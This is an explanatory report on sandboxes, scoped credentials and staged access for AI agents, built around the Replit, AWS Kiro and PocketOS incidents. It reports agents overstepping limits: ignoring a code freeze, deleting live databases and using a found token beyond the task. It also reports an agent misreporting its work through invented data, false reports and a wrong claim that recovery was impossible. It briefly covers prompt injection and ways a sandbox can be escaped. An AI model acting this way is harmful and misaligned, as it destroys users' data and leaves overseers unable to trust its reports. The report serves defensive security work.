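# Sandboxing and staged access for AI agents

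## Sandboxes, permissions and the comparison with an intern

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools it can act with, such as a command line, a browser or a database. Companies use agents to write software, run cloud systems and handle email. The same tools let an agent delete files, overwrite databases or send private data to strangers, and organisations have two main ways of limiting that damage. One is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside it can reach. The other is staged access, which gives an agent read access first and adds write access in steps as evidence about the agent accumulates. In 2026 six government agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on the subject, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security publishes as *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*.

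### Why an agent has its user's permissions

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then outputs a request to use one of them, such as a command that runs software tests. A surrounding program, the harness, checks this request against its rules and passes it to the operating system, which runs the command with ordinary permissions. The harness adds the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools or reaches a limit on steps. A course at UT Austin uses the example of Claude Fable 5 as the model and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the harness.

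An agent ordinarily runs with the permissions of whoever started it. The essay *Your coding agent has your keys* explains that the operating system treats a coding agent on a laptop, and every program the agent starts, as processes under the user's account. Unix file permissions work by account, so if a user can open a private key, the user's agent can too.

With online services the same thing happens through credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a system that their holder may act. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw-type agents, which are open-source assistants that run on a person's own machine and work across email, calendars and files. These agents can't do their job without the user's account credentials. The automation company UiPath explains in *Governance and trust* that an agent signed in with your account can do anything you can do, and no separate setting restricts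 it. Limiting its access requires a dedicated identity with only the permissions the work needs, and creating one takes more effort than using the login that already exists. In Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat*, the security chief of the grocery-delivery company Instacart says that giving agents one's own full access is among the most dangerous user habits he sees.

Whether an agent should have its own identity is still unsettled. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineers ask whether an agent should be a separate account holder or an extension of its user, and guess that the answer may be a blend. The US government's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, is still taking comments on the issue through its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* project. The question matters a good deal after an accident. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026)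 describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool ran but give no way to work out who authorised the action, or under what role.

### Least privilege, scope and staging

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency and used it to examine Multics, an early operating system that many people shared. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the classic statement of the rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they applied it to every program and every user. They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to examine when someone suspects that a privilege has been misused.

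Saltzer noticed in 1973 that most violations in Multics seemed to come from short-term programming convenience. Microsoft describes a similar pattern with agents. A team gives its agent a broad "Reader" role because the job is only to look for problems and the role is quick to set up. Later the team wants the agent to fix what it finds, and someone adds a wider permission than the fix requires instead of redesigning the role.

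Read access lets its holder see data, and write access lets its holder change or delete it. This distinction is part of a credential's scope, which is the set of actions and resources the credential allows. A token that can read one table of a database has a small scope, while an administrator's token for the same company's cloud account may allow its holder to delete every database in the account. Microsoft recommends limiting scope by resource (only this workspace), by data (only documents with a certain label) and by operation (read, write, export or administer). It also recommends separate roles for reading and writing, with any higher privilege expiring when the task ends.

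Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to the programs Saltzer had in mind. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. The app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's purpose depends on what the user has just typed. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code, and say that the work is done. The agent needs only to open that issue's page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. A program could try to infer the right permissions from each request, but by then the agent may have read text from strangers, and that text may contain instructions. Security researchers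 use the term prompt injection for text that an agent reads and follows as an instruction although its user did not intend it to. It is easier to grant every permission that any likely task might need, but least privilege forbids this.

Organisations also separate systems by what depends on them. Production means the live systems and data that customers rely on. A staging environment is a copy of production where engineers try changes before releasing them. It is one kind of test environment, which is any setting meant to have no real effects. The separation depends on credentials, because an agent in staging can damage production if a token there also opens production.

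### Kinds of sandbox

Slides from the same UT Austin course, *Permissions and sandboxing*, divide control of an agent into what it can touch and when it must ask. A sandbox limits what the agent can touch. The agent asks through an approval prompt, a request that a person allow an action before the agent takes it.

Rules inside the harness are a weak substitute for a sandbox. A user might forbid every command that starts with `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The agent could still run a script that deletes the same folder, because the harness checks the command's text and not what the program does. Likewise, if a rule blocks the agent's file-reading tool from a folder of private keys, the agent can still print those keys from the command line. A sandbox enforces the limit beneath the harness, so it applies to every program the agent starts.

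The lightest sandbox restricts an ordinary process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection against a configured list. The usual tool is bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The user lists which folders the agent may read, which it may write to, and which network destinations it may reach. Everything else is blocked. Engineers at Anthropic point out that both file and network limits are necessary. Without network limits, an agent could send out the keys it finds, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system until it regained network access. One known weakness is that the process shares its kernel with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let it escape. Another is that the network filter in Anthropic's own version, by default, relies on the host name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt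 the traffic, so a program can sometimes disguise a forbidden connection as a permitted one. These details come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for organisations that run its agents.

A container is an isolated set of processes with its own view of the file system, the running programs and the network. It normally still shares the host's kernel. Anthropic rates a container's strength as dependent on setup, which seems fair. An administrator can make the container's system files read-only, cut off the external network, cap memory and remove privileges that a process could use to gain more. But if the administrator mounts the user's home folder, cloud passwords included, the container protects very little of value. Someone also has to build and update the image, the bundle of files from which each container starts.

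Google's gVisor reduces the risk of containers sharing the host machine's kernel. In a standard container, every system call (a program's request to the kernel, for instance to open a file) goes straight to that kernel. gVisor intercepts these calls and handles most of them itself, so an attacker would have to break gVisor first and would still have only limited access to the real kernel. The slowdown depends on the work. Pure calculation runs at full speed, and simple system calls take about twice as long. Work that opens and closes many files can run 10 to 200 times slower, by Anthropic's figures, which is a problem when compiling large programs.

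A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host, but an attacker can still target the hypervisor, the software that does the simulating. Anthropic warns that virtual machines are therefore not automatically safer than gVisor. They usually take the most effort to set up, but they can start quickly. Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine, boots in under 125 milliseconds.

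Start-up time matters more for agents than for most software, because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. If an agent ran forty commands in a minute and each needed a fresh environment that took 300 milliseconds to start, the user would wait an extra twelve seconds. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present their own process sandbox, which starts in about 6 milliseconds, and list typical start-up times for its competitors. The table lists those times alongside Anthropic's ratings of strength.

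| Kind of sandbox | Example | Strength (Anthropic) | Start-up (Wang and Zheng) | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on a process | bubblewrap | Good | about 30 ms | Shares the host's kernel |
| Container | Docker, without administrator rights | Depends on setup | about 300 ms | Shares the host's kernel; images need upkeep |
| Container with intercepted kernel calls | gVisor | Excellent if set up correctly | about 200 ms | File-heavy work slows sharply |
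| Virtual machine | Firecracker | Excellent if set up correctly | about 100 ms | Most effort to set up |

Wang and Zheng have a product to promote, Sandlock, and they report measuring start-up times themselves only for Sandlock and for Docker in its usual form, which took about 44 times as long. Still, the figures suggest that stronger separation does not have to mean a slower start. For hostile code from many customers on shared machines, Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine over Sandlock.

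None of the four makes an agent harmless. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that an agent with any outgoing network access can still leak what it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still ruin it. The four also differ in what they confine. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands and whatever they start, but not the agent's file tools or the add-on programs that connect it to other services. Confining everything requires one of the heavier arrangements or a separate tool that wraps the whole agent.

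A sandbox also protects only the machine. If the agent can reach a company's cloud service and holds a credential that allows it to delete databases there, even the strongest virtual machine leaves those databases exposed. Anthropic suggests keeping credentials outside the sandbox and having a proxy (a relay program) add them to approved requests as they leave, so the agent cannot copy or leak them. But a request that passes through the proxy still carries the credential's full permissions, so the scope of those permissions matters as much as before.

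### The chance of harm and the size of it

Anthropic's engineers divide the risk of using an agent into how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. They call the most damage an agent could do with the access it has its "blast radius". They write that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the blast radius grows as agents gain abilities and access. When they wrote, the company routinely gave its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

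Training makes harmful actions less likely, and so do approval prompts when people read them. Sandboxes and read-only credentials mostly limit the damage a harmful action can do. A small example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters.

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks a month on a company's customer database, and one task in 10,000 ends in a command that wipes it. The company can expect a wipe about every ten months. If each wipe costs $500,000, the average loss is $50,000 a month. A better model that errs half as often cuts the average loss to $25,000 a month, though each wipe still costs $500,000. Now suppose the company keeps the old model but moves it to a staging copy, where a wipe costs $500 in staff time. The agent errs as often as before, but the average loss falls to $50 a month. Improving the model alone would achieve this only if the error rate fell to one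 in ten million tasks.

Using a staging copy also costs money, because someone has to check the agent's changes before they go to production. At five minutes a task and $60 an hour, the checks cost $5,000 a month. This is cheap compared with an expected loss of $50,000, even if the checker misses a few things. If the model wiped the database only once in a million tasks, the expected loss would be $500 a month and the checks would cost ten times what they saved. A company that could not survive a single $500,000 loss might pay for them anyway.

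### The intern comparison

People often explain sandboxes and permissions to newcomers by comparing an agent to an intern. In *Sandboxing*, the software engineer Addy Osmani asks the reader to imagine hiring an intern and handing over "full admin access to your production servers on day one". Administrator access lets its holder change or delete nearly anything. Osmani would give the intern a test environment, where mistakes have no real consequences, and would do the same with an agent.

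Others use the comparison slightly differently. *Treat Agents Like Interns, Not Admins*, from the flight-data company OAG, uses it to argue for least privilege, meaning that an agent, like a junior employee, should get exactly the access its job requires. *AI agent security*, from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, recommends thinking of agents as "over-privileged interns", insiders who work at machine speed and lack human judgment. It also recommends close monitoring and an emergency stop under human control.

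Taken together, these versions assert three things about agents:

- An agent has limited knowledge of the organisation it works in. It can misread an instruction, or run a command without grasping what else depends on the result.
- An agent is eager. Instacart's security chief, in the Okta piece, speaks of "too helpful" agents that can get around security controls, without meaning to, on the way to finishing a task.
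- An agent's access is out of proportion to the trust it has earned. It has the permissions of an experienced employee, or of an administrator, before anyone has seen how it behaves.

An agent could have any one of these problems without the others, and they need different remedies. Better instructions might help with missing knowledge but not with excess access. Osmani's remedy is to let the agent work in isolation and accept the result only after a check. This is meant to work even when the agent has misunderstood the job.

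## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's live data while working without the isolation that Osmani recommends. Replit is an online service where people build apps by describing them in ordinary language, a practice nicknamed "vibe coding". The agent writes the code, sets up the database and tests the result. The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was building an app for SaaStr and posting about it daily on X.

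### The deletion and the recovery

Lemkin was enthusiastic at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 17 July, in which he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used" and reported $607.70 in charges on top of his monthly plan. He then complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. He declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was to change nothing. The project also had a file of standing instructions, `replit.md`, which, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, required the agent to show every proposed change first and make none without explicit permission.

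On 18 July Lemkin discovered that his data was gone. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that the database had "appeared empty" and that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. He lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

The agent also said that nobody could undo the damage. Replit has a rollback feature that returns a project to an earlier saved state, but the agent said that it did not cover databases and that every version of the data had been destroyed. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and posted on 19 July that it had worked.

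In a post quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent gave the wrong answer because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* is less forgiving of Lemkin, because Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback reverses database changes. But Replit markets itself to people who can't code, and they are supposed to use it by asking the agent. Someone who believed the answer might have started rebuilding the data by hand. Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, recommends working out how to restore the data before an agent connects to it, and never relying on the agent to say whether recovery is possible.

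The agent's confession drew most of the press coverage. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, at Lemkin's request, scored the damage at 95 out of 100. The confession is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", which looks plainly wrong, since Lemkin had been using it for nine days. Lemkin didn't publish his full prompts. Masad did confirm that the deletion happened.

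The harm was modest. The data was real, but the app was a demo with no paying customers, and The Stack suggests that "production" overstates what it was. Lemkin put his loss at about 100 hours of work. He said it might have been much worse two to four weeks later, once the app was in commercial use.

Lemkin kept using Replit and tried another freeze on 20 July. He posted that apps like Replit offer no way to enforce a freeze, and he said the agent broke this one seconds later. He also said he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do something. The warnings failed in both SaaStr's and The Register's accounts, but SaaStr connects them to the freeze, while The Register connects them to invented data, after the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

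### Why the freeze failed

The freeze was text in the model's input, alongside Lemkin's requests, the project's code and the results of earlier commands. The model produced its next command from all of this. Models usually follow a clear prohibition in their input, but nothing guarantees that they will. No program outside the model checked the command against the freeze, and the database accepted it because the agent's login still had permission to change and delete tables.

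Tianzhou, whose company Bytebase sells software that controls access to databases, writes that a rule in a prompt is "a request, not a lock". In his view, the apparently empty database gave the model a problem to fix, and fixing it outweighed the rule. This explanation is plausible, but it relies largely on the agent's own account.

A lock, in this case, would be a database role. A role is an account inside the database with its own list of permissions, and the database checks that list every time a command arrives. Replit's databases run on PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. In PostgreSQL, an administrator could create a role that can read a table named `executives` and do nothing else to it:

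```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON executives TO agent_reader;
```

`SELECT` is the permission to read. The table below compares what happens when two agents send `DROP TABLE executives;`, which deletes the `executives` table and everything in it. One agent has full rights and an instruction to delete nothing, and the other has only the read-only role.

| Protection | What the agent's role may do | PostgreSQL's reply | Records left |
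|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: "delete nothing" | Anything, as owner of the table | `DROP TABLE` (done) | 0 |
| Read-only role | Read the table | `ERROR: must be owner of table executives` | 1,206 |

The two agents may have made exactly the same mistake for the same reasons. PostgreSQL checks the role's permissions regardless of the agent's reasons or how it phrases the command. Tianzhou describes `db:push` as a wrapper around the database commands `DROP` and `CREATE`, so a rule in the harness against the word "drop" would have missed it. The role would have stopped it, because PostgreSQL checks permissions in the database itself, where the deletion would happen.

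Instructions are still worth giving, since they take little effort and probably prevent many mistakes. A role blocks only the actions its permissions leave out, so an agent that can edit records but not delete them could still overwrite all 1,206 with nonsense.

Replit could not have given Lemkin's agent a read-only role, because an agent that builds an app has to create, alter and delete tables, often many times a day. At the time, Replit apps used one database for previews, testing and live data, so the permissions the agent needed for its ordinary work also let it delete the live records. Lemkin hadn't realised that the preview and live databases were the same, and SaaStr writes that this never occurred to the team.

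### What Replit changed

Masad responded on 20 July, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible". He announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically and that staging environments would follow. He also noted that Replit offered one-click restoration from backups, and Fortune lists rollback improvements among the changes. Replit was also working on a planning-only mode, in which a user could discuss the project with the agent without risking the code.

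Replit now normally keeps development and production databases separate. Replit's *Development and production* explains that every app works with two databases, and the agent can change only the development one. A setting named `DATABASE_URL` holds the address and password that a program uses to connect. It points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. The agent can usually read live data, but only through a read replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes.

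In July 2025 heise online reported that the separation would reach all users and applications within weeks, but it took longer for older apps. Under Replit's earlier system, copying an app also copied its `DATABASE_URL`, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

Rollback has become more complicated. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the agent periodically saves the whole project, including the database, and a user can return to any of these checkpoints with a click. By default, a rollback doesn't change the database, and the user must tick an option to restore the development data too. Production data needs a separate procedure, which restores that database to a chosen moment. There is good reason to keep the procedures separate, because returning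 a live database to yesterday's state also erases any orders placed since, but a user in Lemkin's position now has to know which procedure applies to which database.

Replit launched a planning-only mode, Plan mode, with its own switch. Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode* described it as read-only, meaning the agent would read the project and give advice but not change any files. Replit's *Plan mode* now states that "the Plan toggle is no longer used", because the models can recognise when a request needs planning. A user who wants a plan and no changes should say so explicitly in the request. For the project's code and development database, the user is again relying on an instruction, as Lemkin was. If the agent ignores it, the consequences should be milder than in 2025, because the live database has its own protection and the checkpoints can undo most of the other changes.

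Other companies define planning by what the agent can run. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a planning mode in which the agent may run only read-only commands, such as listing files, and read-only database queries.

Lemkin's company reasonably doubted from the start that a planning mode would amount to a freeze. A freeze should bind everyone working on a project until someone with authority lifts it, whereas a planning mode ends as soon as the user asks the agent to build something.

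### Limits of a separate development database

Separating the development and production databases would almost certainly have prevented the deletion of Lemkin's data, but it leaves other ways to damage live data. One problem is that development data is rarely much like live data. Replit's *Production Databases* describes it as test data, dummy records and small datasets. Suppose an agent adds a rule that no two customers may share an email address. The change works in a development database of 20 invented customers with different addresses, but fails in a live database of 50,000 because a few customers signed up twice with the same address. Replit lists this among the changes that need care, along with adding a required field to a table that already has rows.

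Its remedy is a publish preview, a temporary copy of production where the user can try the new version before publishing it. Copying real customer records into the development database would also make tests more realistic, but it would put private data where the agent experiments.

When a user publishes an app, Replit updates the structure of the live database to match the agent's changes in the development database. If the agent has removed a column, such as customers' phone numbers, publishing removes it from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could lose data and waits for approval. Renaming a column is also risky, because software can easily treat it as deleting one column and adding another. Replit warns that the data is lost unless the user confirms the rename when asked. The last safeguard therefore depends on the user reading and understanding the question, and many of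 Replit's customers have never worked with a database.

The restriction on the agent doesn't apply to the code it writes. Once published, that code runs with the production `DATABASE_URL` and can delete whatever the app can delete. For example, an agent might write a nightly job that removes accounts with no recorded login. The job might delete only three test accounts in development, then delete every production customer whose records came from an older system that never stored login dates. Because the job doesn't change the database's structure, a check for risky structural changes would not catch it.

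Finally, separation fails if the agent can reach production credentials. Replit's guarantee covers the production database that Replit manages, but some apps keep their live data with another provider. Their owners store the connection details in the project's Secrets, which holds passwords and keys and which the agent can check. If those details allow writing, the agent can change the live data. Replit also tells users not to paste production connection strings into a chat, because they contain the database password. An agent may also find production credentials that nobody gave it, as happened at PocketOS during a staging task in April 2026.

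## The Amazon outage of December 2025

Professional engineers can run into similar trouble. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, normally requires a colleague's approval before anyone changes production systems. Yet an AWS outage in mid-December 2025 involved Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon both sells and uses itself. Amazon denies that Kiro caused the outage.

### The report and Amazon's reply

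The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account, in which AWS engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. An environment is the set of servers and settings that a service runs on. Rebuilding one from scratch is often a sensible repair in staging, where the wait doesn't matter, but in production customers may lose the service until the rebuild finishes.

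Amazon published a rebuttal, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. In it, Amazon said the outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon also said that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. According to The Standard, an AWS spokesperson told Reuters that the region was one of two in mainland China.

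Amazon and the Financial Times agree that Cost Explorer failed in one region in December, that an AI tool was in use, and that AWS later made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The 13-hour duration and the plan to delete the environment come from the newspaper's unnamed sources. Amazon calls the event "brief" without giving its length and doesn't mention the plan in its rebuttal.

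Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. So a second incident did occur, but Amazon has published too little about it to show what the agent did.

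### Agent error or user error

A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro fix a problem "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". On this view, Kiro made the decisive mistake by choosing a repair that would take down a live service, and nobody stopped it. An engineer who knew that customers were using Cost Explorer would probably have looked for a less disruptive repair first.

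Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls". If the engineer's role had been set up correctly, AWS would have refused the deletion. With the faulty role, an ordinary script or a human mistake could have caused the same outage. Amazon adds that it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. But that default is easy to override. Kiro's *Managing tool permissions* lists a `trust-all` command that approves every tool at once. Neither side has said whether the engineers had used it.

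Both accounts can be true, because the outage required a destructive command and a role that permitted it. Amazon has a good argument for fixing the role first. But its claim that any tool could have caused the outage shows only that the accident was possible without AI. Amazon hasn't published figures that would show whether an agent was more likely than a person to cause it.

Amazon's own security advice gives a reason to think that the same misconfigured role is more dangerous when an agent uses it than when a developer does. In *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, AWS explains that developers' administrator roles are broad because developers use judgment about what to delete and when. An agent with the same role works without that judgment and can make thousands of requests in seconds.

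The Decoder argues that the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation. This criticism seems unfair, since companies often add checks after human mistakes, and peer review also catches such mistakes.

### How an agent inherits an engineer's role

A role in AWS is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Amazon hasn't published the exact arrangement, but for a coding agent on an engineer's laptop it usually works like this:

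1. The engineer signs in to AWS and takes on a role, say `prod-admin`. This leaves credentials on the laptop, either in a file or in environment variables, which are settings that programs receive when they start.
2. She starts the agent from the same command line, and it receives the same variables and access to the same files.
3. The agent runs a command to delete an environment. Amazon's command-line program looks for credentials in the usual places, finds hers and signs the request with them.
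4. AWS checks the signature and looks up what `prod-admin` may do. The role permits deletion, so AWS deletes the environment.

Nobody in this sequence decides that the agent should be able to delete production. The engineer received that permission earlier, perhaps for a different job, and the agent got it by running on her laptop.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a related problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed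 the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to the folder for one purpose, and a user got it to use that permission for another. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write there.

Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy. AWS gives the example of an agent meant only to look things up in a database. Someone without access to the database writes text that directs the agent to change or delete records, and the agent's credentials allow it to do so.

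The Kiro outage is a looser fit because no outsider took part and the engineer already had permission to delete the environment. It is similar in that the database or cloud service checks whether the credential allows an action, but cannot check whether anyone granted that permission for the current task.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies one resource and carries the permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output. Since the user had no capability for the billing file, they could not trick the compiler into writing to it. Similarly, an engineer would give an agent only the credentials for its particular task, instead of all the credentials the engineer has.

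### A separate identity for the agent

AWS recommends creating roles specifically for agents, with fewer permissions than the equivalent human roles. An agent configured to use a role such as `agent-dev-role` then makes requests with that role's credentials instead of the engineer's.

A security team can limit this role further with a permission boundary, which sets the most that the role can ever allow. A company that controls the agent's code can also attach a session policy, a narrower list of permissions for a single task. With both in place, AWS allows an action only if the role, the boundary and the session policy all allow it. For example, if the role allows reading, updating and deleting, the boundary allows reading and updating, and the session policy allows only reading, the agent can only read. If someone later adds too many permissions to the role, as apparently happened before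 the December outage, the boundary still blocks deletion.

Users of a ready-made agent such as Kiro can't add session policies while it runs, so the agent's role must have narrow permissions from the start.

The credentials can also be short-lived. In AWS's example, they expire after an hour, which limits how long a thief could use a stolen copy. Expiry would probably have done little to prevent the December outage, because an agent can request a deletion within seconds of receiving its credentials.

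A separate role works only if the agent doesn't also pick up the engineer's credentials. *HowTo give Kiro safe access to your AWS environment* (2026) recommends giving Kiro its own settings folder, which lists only roles meant for Kiro, and an empty credentials file so that Amazon's software doesn't fall back on another one. The engineer then asks Kiro to list the available profiles, which are the saved settings for each role. If `prod-admin` appears, the separation has failed. This guards well against accidents, but the original credentials may still be on the laptop under the same user account. An agent that searched the disk could find them unless a sandbox blocked that folder.

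A separate identity can also bring back Hardy's problem. If a whole team shares one agent whose role can change production, a new engineer with no production access could change production by asking the agent to do it. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes a way to avoid this. An administrator can set a ceiling on the user's own privileges, so the agent can do only what both the user's roles and the ceiling permit.

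Amazon now uses agents with restricted access in its own operations. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro's own service. It has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. After an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning, it posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and an engineer decided what to do. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, so the restriction seems to hinder it little. If this agent concluded that an environment needed rebuilding, it could recommend the rebuild but couldn't use its AWS access to delete anything.

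Separate identities for individual agents may soon be easier to set up. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed them at its annual conference, about a year after the outage.

### Approval by a second person

Under second-person approval, the system applies a production change only after someone other than its author, who is also authorised, agrees to it. The reviewer doesn't share all the author's assumptions and can ask obvious questions. A reviewer who saw a plan to delete and recreate a live environment would probably ask what customers would use in the meantime. Review is weaker when the danger is hard to see, for instance when a deletion is a side effect of a long script.

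If a team of ten engineers makes 40 production changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, review takes nearly seven hours a day, almost one person's full-time job. If agents raise the number of changes to 400, review takes about 67 hours a day, which would occupy more than eight of the ten engineers. Waiting for review can also prolong an outage, for example when a repair is ready at three in the morning and the second engineer is asleep.

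One response is to review less carefully. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers more approval prompts, can affect reviewers too. Budichenko (2026) warns in *AI Agents for Incident Response* that people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions".

Another response is to exempt agents from the approval requirement. According to the Financial Times, the engineers in both incidents didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. With an exemption, a change may reach production without anyone having examined it. Engineers in a hurry also have a reason to route their work through an agent, because that is the quickest way to get a change into production.

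Agents can weaken a two-person review rule even without a formal exemption. AWS publishes a walkthrough in which Kiro runs unattended, with its main tools approved in advance. Kiro writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main code. A developer reviews the fix, and an automated system deploys it after approval. This is much safer than letting Kiro change production directly, but only one person has to look at the fix. If the engineer who assigned the task can also approve the result, the system may record an author and a reviewer when only one human was involved. A company that wants two people to check each change should count that engineer as the author and require a colleague to approve it.

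Amazon didn't explain in its rebuttal how its new rule handles this. The Stack asked whether "production access" includes access for an agent. The phrase could also mean that a colleague reviews the decision to give someone access, rather than each change made with it. That review might have caught the engineer's excessive permissions. But an engineer who properly holds permission to delete an environment could still let an agent use that permission without a colleague reviewing the deletion.

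Reviewing each change would close that gap, as long as no change can reach production without review. If an agent finds a token that lets it delete live data directly, no colleague sees the command before it runs.

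## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database on 24 April 2026. The company makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

### What happened

PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, set to run Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Railway, a hosting company, ran PocketOS's servers and databases. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It looked for another credential and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. The token worked with Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands. The agent used the token to send a `volumeDelete` command with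 the ID of a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. That volume held the production database, and Railway deleted it immediately. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

Crane wrote on Saturday, April 25, that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also gives the 24th. Some reports imply a later date. For example, Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the 26th the day after the incident.

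The volume's backups were deleted with it, and the newest one Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from emails, calendars and Stripe payment records. He had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

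Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, who announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. So most of the harm came from the two days when nobody at PocketOS knew a usable copy existed.

### What would have stopped the deletion

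PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed every other action in Railway's API. Crane wrote that Railway gave no warning of this and that customers couldn't limit a token by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's public response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes part of this. He explains that this was an account token, the broadest kind, and that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

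The narrower tokens might not have helped. According to Railway's *Public API*, a workspace token covers one workspace and a project token covers one environment in one project, but Railway lists no way to restrict either to particular operations. If the domains belonged to the live service, a project token for managing them would have covered the production environment, and it could probably have deleted the production volume too. A token limited to domain operations would have stopped the deletion. Railway offers that kind of choice only through OAuth, a system in which a user approves specific permissions for an outside app.

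An expiry date on PocketOS's token might also have prevented the deletion. The token was long-lived, so it still worked when the agent came across it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a research system called PORTICO that issues a token for one subtask and revokes it when the subtask ends.

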